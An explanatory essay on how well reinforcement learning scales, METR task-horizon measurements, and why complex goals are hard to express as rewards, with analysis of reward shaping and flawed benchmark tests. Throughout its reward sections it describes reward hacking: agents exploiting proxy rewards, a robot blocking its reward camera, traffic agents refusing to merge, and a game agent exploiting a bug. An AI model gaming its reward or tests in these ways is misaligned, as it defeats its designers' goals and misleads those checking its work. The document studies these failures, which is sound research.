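In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tried to measure how quickly reinforcement learning improves a model as companies spend more on it. Ord compares reinforcement learning with inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. A model can use more inference by reasoning for longer.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with computation. Using 100 times more computation for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the second slope is about half the first, Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take twice as many tenfold increases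 in computation, which is 10,000 times more instead of 100.

The figure depends on rounding. A gain of 33 points from two tenfold increases in training is 16.5 points per increase, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more training. A later OpenAI graph, which combines o1 and its successor o3, is closer to his estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

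Companies could afford this slow improvement while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost. In Ord's example, if a company uses 1% as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in ability before further increases became too expensive.

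It is tempting to explain the shallow slope by the lack of information in each reward, and Ord says the two fit together. But a constant inefficiency can't explain it. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of computation:

score = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

If a second method extracts only 1/10,000 as much information from the same computation, its score is

a + b × log₁₀(computation/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(computation)

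The second method starts lower, but each tenfold increase in computation still adds b points. Its slope is shallower only if it becomes less efficient as training continues.

Attempts that get longer during training could halve the slope. If an attempt's length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computation grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in computation yields only ten times as many rewards. Low information per token could therefore explain part of Ord's result, but only if models reason for longer and longer as they train.

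*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, questions the estimate because it rests on a few points read from graphs, some of which have no numbers on the horizontal axis. The slope also varies with the training method. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in computation, though both used much less computation than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently while training was cheap.

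Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, and that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But it argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

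The falling price addresses Ord's concern about the cost of using models, but it has little to do with how fast they learn. The point about training methods matters more here, because if a better method can double the slope, the figure of 10,000 describes how OpenAI trained two models and may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. Neither side has detailed data from recent models, because companies keep their training curves confidential.

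### Longer tasks in practice

Such poor feedback might be expected to stall progress on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked this progress by timing how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

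METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that models often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. The formula qⁿ predicts this, but the measured curves don't fit it closely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of work, an 80% chance of success at 27 minutes would imply only a 9% chance at 4 hours 49 minutes, rather than the measured 50%.

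Part of the explanation may be that models can notice and correct mistakes. Tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons other than length, so a model may fail at some short ones and succeed at some long ones. The time a task takes a person is only a rough measure of how many steps have to go right.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay on the data, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation.

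METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The slowdown had not appeared by then, according to press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

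This counts against the idea that thin feedback soon stops progress on long tasks. It doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because horizons measure what finished models can do, not how efficiently they learned to do it. Better pretraining, longer reasoning and larger budgets may all have contributed.

The estimates are also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update. In January, METR (2026) replaced some of the tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

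The choice of tasks matters even more for feedback. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few punish mistakes severely. The tasks therefore leave out much of the work where one irreversible error ruins the result, or where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

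Records from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark does. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that Google and OpenAI published on their staff's use of AI. After Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long.

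Part of this gap arises because the sources measure time differently. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

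Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same report gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train by reinforcement learning. It may take months to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing, so each attempt provides very little feedback, and experts may still disagree about whether it succeeded.

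## Why a complex goal is hard to write down as a reward

Experts may disagree about whether a research project succeeded, but most people recognise a tidy kitchen. A robot, however, can learn only from a rule that turns events in the kitchen into numbers, and that rule is hard to write even with unlimited time for training.

### A reward for the kitchen

Suppose the designer starts with a reward of 1 for each dish the robot puts in the dishwasher. The robot can then score well by loading clean plates from the cupboard. If the designer counts only dirty dishes, the robot gains by dirtying more of them. The designer therefore decides to score the state of the kitchen at the end of the evening. Since the robot could still throw the dishes away, the new formula also includes a penalty for losses, along with a small charge for time:

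reward = −(dirty dishes left out) − w × (dishes broken or missing) − 0.01 × (seconds taken)

The designer must now choose the weight w. Suppose careful handling takes 20 seconds per dish and breaks one dish in 1,000, while fast handling takes 10 seconds and breaks one in 50. Fast handling lowers the time penalty by 0.1 per dish and raises the average breakage penalty by 0.019 × w, so it scores higher whenever w is below about 5.3. The robot therefore rushes if w is 5 but takes care if w is 6. Few families could say whether a broken dish is as bad as five dirty ones or six, and their answer would depend on the dish. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark that it is challenging to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

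The formula also assumes that the robot's sensors can count dirty dishes. A camera counts only the dishes it can see, so a greasy pan in a drawer scores as well as a clean one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the camera and the object and fooled the model that supplied its reward. Other failures, such as leaving the milk out too long, leave no visible trace.

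Side effects are changes that the agent causes but its reward does not measure. The formula has no term for water use, so the robot may run the dishwasher for a single cup. It may also leave the floor wet or wake the baby. The designer can add a term for each of these, but every new term needs its own weight and sensor. A general penalty for changing anything would not solve the problem, because cleaning also changes the kitchen.

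### Whether one number can express any goal

Some goals might be impossible to express as a reward, even for a designer with perfect sensors and unlimited time. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal can be expressed this way. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, or scalar, that the agent receives.

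*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between gambles on histories. It proves that a reward matching these preferences exists if and only if they meet five conditions. The kitchen examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
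|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | The family has no view on how a quiet evening compares with a clean oven |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Clean dishes matter more than clean counters, counters more than floors, and floors more than dishes |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Work as fast as possible, but keep average breakages below a limit |
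| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in tidiness justifies any risk of burning a child |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event | Wipe the table in either direction, but don't change direction |

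The first four conditions come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a single number can rate each complete history. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the rating, but calculating it may require a record of everything that happened before. The fifth condition removes the need for this record. If it holds, then

value of (event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × value of future

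where r is the reward and γ is the factor in the table. A reward of this kind, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, is a Markov reward. Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards.

The independence condition rules out some goals that sound sensible. Suppose a family wants its robot to clean as much as possible while breaking an average of at most one dish per 100 evenings. Careful work earns 80 points an evening and breaks nothing. Fast work earns 100 points but breaks two dishes per 100 evenings, so the family prefers careful work. Now suppose the robot is switched off for half the evenings. Careful work on the other evenings averages 40 points overall, while fast work averages 50 and breaks only one dish per 100 evenings. The family now prefers fast work, even though the idle evenings are the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example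 to show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that most real decisions involve several conflicting aims. It points out that the original paper suggests several possible rewards for a kitchen robot, including the user's healthy eating, positive feedback and endorphin levels. A robot with a scalar reward has to pursue one of these or combine them into a single number.

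Designers usually combine several goals into one reward with a weighted sum, but Vamplew and colleagues object that no choice of weights can produce certain compromises. Suppose one way of cleaning scores 10 for tidiness and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to one, the third always scores 4 overall, while the better of the first two scores at least 5. The weighted sum therefore never selects the third, even though a family that wants some tidiness and some quiet every evening would choose it.

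This objection counts against weighted sums more than against scalar rewards. The designer could reward the robot at the end of each evening with the lower of its two scores, which is a single number and favours the compromise. Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger example, lexicographic preferences, which put one aim absolutely before another, as in the rule about burning a child. No scalar reward can represent such preferences in general. However, they violate the continuity condition, so the two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether such preferences should count as goals. There is some reason to doubt that people hold them. A robot that put safety absolutely first would stand still, since nearly every movement in a kitchen carries a tiny risk to a child.

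Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. A robot that has learned about tidiness and noise separately can change its behaviour as soon as the baby falls asleep, whereas a robot trained only on the total can't separate out the part that came from noise. This advantage remains even if a suitable scalar reward exists. The proof that one exists is also of limited use to the kitchen robot's designer, who would need to know the family's preferences over every possible history to find that reward.

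### Goals that need memory

Abel and colleagues showed that Markov rewards can't express some very simple tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Suppose, for example, that a robot walks round a kitchen island, wiping its four sides. It may go clockwise or anticlockwise but must not change direction. Its state is the side it has reached, and its reward depends only on that side and its next move. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, so that an endless walk has a finite return.

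Suppose some reward makes "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" both optimal. Each policy visits all four sides, so each must be optimal from every side. At each side, moving in either direction and then acting optimally therefore gives the best possible return, so any mixture of the two policies is also optimal. A robot that moves clockwise from the north side and anticlockwise from the east side loses no reward, even though it walks back and forth between them forever and never wipes the other two sides.

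The designer can fix this by adding the robot's last direction to the state. A reward of 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for reversing it then expresses the goal exactly. This raises the number of states from four to eight, ignoring the first move. Goals that depend on more of the past need more memory, and each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of states, so ten facts multiply it by 1,024. In the worst-case bound for tasks without useful structure, the number of episodes rises by the same factor, so adding the memory needed to express a goal can also slow learning.

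Such tasks also arise when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. For each experimental setting, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

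Their test runs quickly and produces a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, which a designer who needs a robot to learn the task is unlikely to have. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A company that sells the same robot to many households may therefore be unable to use the same reward for all of them.

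### What optimisation does with an incomplete reward

Even when a perfect reward exists, the designer will probably write one that leaves something out. Even a small omission can cause great harm, because the agent will give up any amount of what was left out to increase its reward slightly.

Suppose a robot has 60 minutes to divide between tidying and food safety. The family values each at the natural logarithm of the minutes spent on it, so the first few minutes matter most. The reward counts only tidying. At first, the robot spends ten minutes on each and wastes the rest.

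| Minutes tidying | Minutes on food safety | Proxy reward | Value to the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 30 | 30 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| 59 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 59.99 | 0.01 | 4.09 | −0.51 |

Early in training, both scores can rise as the robot wastes less time. Later, the robot can raise the proxy reward only by taking time from food safety. Between the last two rows, the proxy reward rises by about 0.01 while the value to the family falls by 4.6. As the time for food safety approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Skalse and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which applies when each aim has diminishing returns and takes more and more resources to pursue further.

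The learning algorithm works as intended throughout, and DeepMind (2020) attributes such failures to a misstated task. A better algorithm would therefore reach the last row of the table sooner.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies can never cause this kind of harm. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

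where J is the return a policy can expect. In other words, switching from π to π′ would improve the proxy score and worsen the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each list in the table gives the rewards for the three rooms in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
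| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen alone |

In this example, it is safe to leave out one of the three rooms but not two. In the last two rows, the same proxy goes from safe to unsafe when the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3. A designer who is unsure of the true values can't tell which case applies.

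The safe cases also depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can choose at random each day, the first proxy in the table becomes hackable. Under that proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten scores 0.9. The true scores are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

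Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either the proxy or the true reward rates all policies equally, or the two rank all policies in the same order. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and random policies let the agent adjust these frequencies by small amounts. Outside these two cases, the rewards weight the frequencies differently enough that some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

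Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can avoid the problem, but restricting it to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't. If at least two policies on the finite list behave differently, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the reward and doesn't give them all the same score.

The theorem shows only that harm is possible, not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policy it underrates is one the agent would never discover. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could in theory solve climate change.

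*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to everyday use. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, a kitchen robot with an imperfect reward is acceptable as long as it does no worse than the people whose work it copied. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard and proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired rewards meet it. Such a proof is consistent with the earlier theorem, because a reward can rank many policies wrongly and still lead to one that beats the base policy.

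### More capable agents and worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often imperfect rewards cause harm. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

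In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. The table groups the results by the kind of mistake in the proxy.

| Mistake | Example | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

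Wrong weights did less damage than wrong measures, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. Pan and colleagues also chose the mistakes themselves, so the five failures don't show how often real designers go wrong.

The clearest failure involved cars joining a motorway. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its reward was the average speed of all traffic. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one car waits to join. If it merges and traffic slows to 27, the reward is 27. If it stays still, the reward is 28.6, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

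Which insulin agent did better depends on whose goal the true reward represents. Larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk more, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost to a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 extra units. The larger agent's treatment cost more overall, though a wealthy patient might still have preferred it.

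Training time and the precision of the agent's control also mattered. In *Riverraid*, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, even though larger agents had shown no such decline. When Pan and colleagues gave an agent finer control over acceleration in the traffic task, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A larger action space can slow learning, and it may also give the agent more ways to satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal. The evidence for this comes from one task and one size of agent.

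Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together does not rule out these failures. In most of the tested cases the two did rise together, even for agents that had finished training, and reward hacking still occurred. The correlation describes the situations the agent already reaches, so it is weak evidence about the unusual situations that further training may lead it to seek out.

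Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested several detectors on five traffic and epidemic tasks, using a score on which random guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%. The best results were close to 90%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

An incomplete reward can work well if the behaviour it encourages also serves the goal. In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and earned a high proxy reward without playing.

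### How designers write rewards

Designers often know exactly how they would measure success but choose a different reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the true measure is often a sparse reward, which is hard to learn from. Designers therefore replace it with a reward that gives more feedback, which can introduce a mistake even though the original goal was easy to state.

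The designer trains an agent, watches what it does, adjusts the reward and tries again. In computational experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that this process can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings. Such a reward works partly because of that algorithm's quirks and may fail with a different algorithm. They found similar evidence when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions.

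The experts also tended to score each action in each state separately, with higher scores for better actions. This leads to mistakes because the agent maximises the total. Suppose a designer gives a kitchen robot 1 point for putting a dirty dish in the dishwasher and −0.5 for taking one out. Each score seems reasonable, but the robot gains 0.5 points every time it takes out a dish and puts it back. If it loads 12 dishes and then does this 100 times, it gets 62 points instead of 12. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known real case in which a simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race.

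Self-driving cars raise the same problem with higher stakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is about rewards for this task, and Pan and colleagues cite it as evidence of reward hacking in driving. A driving reward can go wrong if the penalty for crashing is too small. Suppose a car receives 1 point per kilometre and −100 for a crash. If it crashes once every 200 kilometres, it still averages 100 points between crashes, more than the zero it would get by staying parked. The penalty would have to be a million points to make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres. The designer can check for this problem without training anything, by comparing the total rewards for two outcomes.

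Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists trial-and-error design among several sources of misaligned rewards. Another is reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress and can distort the goal. A third is discounting, which makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. For example, if each second reduces the weight of a reward by 1%, a loss 500 seconds later counts only 0.7% as much as an immediate one. A kitchen robot with this discount would avoid dropping a plate but effectively ignore the risk of serving milk that makes someone ill the next day, even if its reward included an accurate penalty for illness.

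### Mistakes in automatic tests

Repairing software seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because a program called a verifier can run the repaired code and check the result against a fixed test. But people have to write the test, and they can get it wrong. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a prominent set of 500 software repair problems from 12 open-source Python projects, which people checked before the set's release in 2024. The set is meant for measuring what models can do, not for training them, but its tests check code in the same way as a verifier that supplies a reward.

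OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Because OpenAI selected these problems for their high failure rate, the rest may have fewer such faults.

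A test can reject correct code if it requires something that the problem description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. A programmer who has only the description can pass only by luck. A model that was trained on the official solution may pass by reproducing it, so a higher score could reflect better memory as well as better programming. OpenAI identified this exposure as the benchmark's other main fault. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

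OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Faults like these make an evaluation's score misleading. If a developer used the same tests as a reward, training would reinforce whatever code the tests accept and discourage correct code that they reject.

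## How added guidance speeds learning and what it can distort

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also reward the wrong behavior, as with the kitchen robot that earned points by taking out dishes and putting them back. But one form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, base the extra reward on a potential. This is a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

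γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for each step of delay. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and generally pays when it moves back.

Over an episode of H steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_H, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts the same amount. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

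γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the goal state has a potential of zero and ends the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same if the agent never reaches the goal and the episode goes on forever, because γ^H approaches zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode began, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

A time limit can break this result. If the episode stops after H steps in a state with nonzero potential, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) remains, and the agent earns some reward for ending near the goal without reaching it.

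Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

### A corridor of ten cells

Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor with ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and receives a reward of 1 when it steps out of cell 9 through the exit. An untrained agent moves forward or backward with equal probability, except in cell 0, where it can only move forward.

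Let T_k be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell k to the next cell for the first time. T₀ is 1. From any later cell, the agent takes one step, and half the time that step takes it back a cell, so it has to cover both cells again:

T_k = 1 + ½(T_{k−1} + T_k), so T_k = T_{k−1} + 2

The ten averages are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. They add up to 100, so the agent wanders for 100 steps on average before it receives any reward.

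Now let the potential be minus the number of steps to the exit, so that it is −10 in cell 0, −1 in cell 9 and 0 outside. With γ at 0.99, each step forward brings a reward of 1.00 to 1.09 and each step backward a penalty of 0.90 to 0.98, so the agent gets a signal at every step. If it repeats rewarded moves and avoids penalized ones, it needs at most three steps for each cell after the first. On its first attempt, it leaves the corridor after 19 steps on average and 28 at most.

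A designer might instead give a reward of 1 for every step forward and no penalty for stepping back. The table compares the discounted returns of two policies, one that leaves at once and one that walks to cell 9 and then steps back and forth between cells 9 and 8 forever.

| Reward | Leave at once | Pace in front of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for leaving | 0.91 | 0 |
| The same, plus potential-based shaping | 10.91 | 10 |
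| The same, plus 1 for every step forward | 10.5 | 54.1 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 10 to both returns, so leaving is still better by 0.91. The simple bonus makes pacing about five times as valuable as leaving. In the 1990s, an agent on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards its destination and learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that don't come from a potential.

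The proof guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will learn faster. If the designer thought the exit was at the closed end and set the potential accordingly, leaving would still be the best policy, but nearly every early signal would point the agent the wrong way. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives no shaping but starts with value estimates based on the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping. Potential-based shaping thus works like a first guess at the value of each state, which saves time if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad.

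The ideal potential is V\*, the best return the agent can expect from each state. With this potential, the best action in any state earns zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But the designer would have to solve the task first to know V\*.

### How much exploration a rough guess can save

A designer may still have a rough idea of V\*. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) examine how much such an estimate helps. They note that even the best general exploration methods must visit every state at least once in the worst case, while designers mostly rely on hand-written hints.

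They assume that the learner has an estimate Ṽ(s) for every state and that the true value is never more than β times as high:

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

For example, with β = 1.5, a state with an estimate of 0.3 is worth at most 0.45. The analysis also assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent can't reach the same state at two different steps of an episode. A designer can meet the last assumption by including the step number in the state.

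Their algorithm changes UCBVI in two ways. It makes the bonus for rarely tried actions proportional to Ṽ instead of episode length, so the agent is less optimistic about unfamiliar actions from the start. It also caps the agent's value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

The cap is what allows the agent to skip parts of the task. Suppose the best action in a room is worth 0.8, and a door leads to a wing of the building where the cap is 0.45. Once the agent has learned where the door leads, it can't value going through it at much more than 0.45, so it stops doing so. If no other route leads into the wing, the agent never explores the rest of it. The number of visits this takes is on the order of

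(β × highest Ṽ)² / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the best action's value and the cap. With a gap of 0.35 and a highest estimate of 1, that is about 18 visits, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether there are ten rooms behind the door or ten thousand. But if β were 3, the cap would be 0.9. The estimate could then no longer rule out the wing, and the agent would have to explore it.

The main term of their regret bound is proportional to

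H × β × (highest Ṽ) × √(S_left × A × K)

where S_left is the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. A second term grows only with the logarithm of K. An estimate that rules out 99% of the states makes the square root ten times smaller. Since regret grows with √K, the agent then reaches a given average loss in a hundredth of the episodes.

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated mazes with a reward only at the goal. It had lower regret than ordinary UCBVI in all three mazes, and the cap generally contributed more to the improvement than the smaller bonus did. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the right half was irrelevant, but much smaller in a single corridor, which had no irrelevant half. Moderately inaccurate estimates did little harm in an open grid, but poor estimates slowed learning considerably where only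 a few paths led to the goal.

These experiments show how useful a good estimate is, but not whether designers can supply one, because the researchers made their estimates by multiplying each true optimal value by a random factor. In a second set of runs, the learner also had to find β for itself, and it did about as well unless the estimates were very inaccurate. The assumption itself matters more, because if a designer underestimates the states on the best path by more than the factor β, the cap can make that path look worse than it is, and the agent may abandon it.

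### Learning from what a failed attempt achieved

Hindsight replay learns from failed attempts without needing an estimate of progress. Suppose a robot arm aims for a point on the left of a table but ends up at a point on the right. The learner stores the attempt as a failure, then stores a copy with the point on the right as the target. It recalculates the rewards for the copy, which now counts as a success. Because the target is part of the policy's input, learning to reach one point also helps the arm reach nearby points, eventually including the ones it was originally supposed to reach.

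This makes hindsight replay well suited to reaching tasks. Every position of the fingertip is a possible target, a program can determine which target an attempt reached, and movements that end a centimetre apart are similar. Hindsight replay also helped Plappert and colleagues' arm learn to push a box, but the arm learns very little from an attempt in which the gripper never touches the box, because the relabelled goal is to leave the box where it was.

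Relabelling doesn't help an agent open a combination lock. An agent that tries 4-7-1-9 and fails can store the attempt as a success at entering 4-7-1-9, but all it learns about the lock is that this combination doesn't open it. Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a push sends a ball into the left or the right hole with equal probability. In the relabelled attempts, the ball always goes into the hole that is now the target. A learner trained only on those attempts would conclude that the push always works, although it works half the time.

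Open-ended goals lack most of the conditions this method depends on. If a kitchen robot drops a plate, a program could relabel the attempt as a success at breaking the plate, but practising that doesn't help the robot learn to keep a kitchen tidy. Before a failed research project could be relabelled, someone would have to work out what it did achieve and whether that was worth learning to repeat.

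### Starting with an easier version

A curriculum begins with an easier version of the task. In the corridor, a designer could start the agent in cell 9, where half of all first steps exit the corridor, and move the starting point back as the agent improves. The simulated assembly robot learned in a similar way, beginning some episodes with the parts nearly in place.

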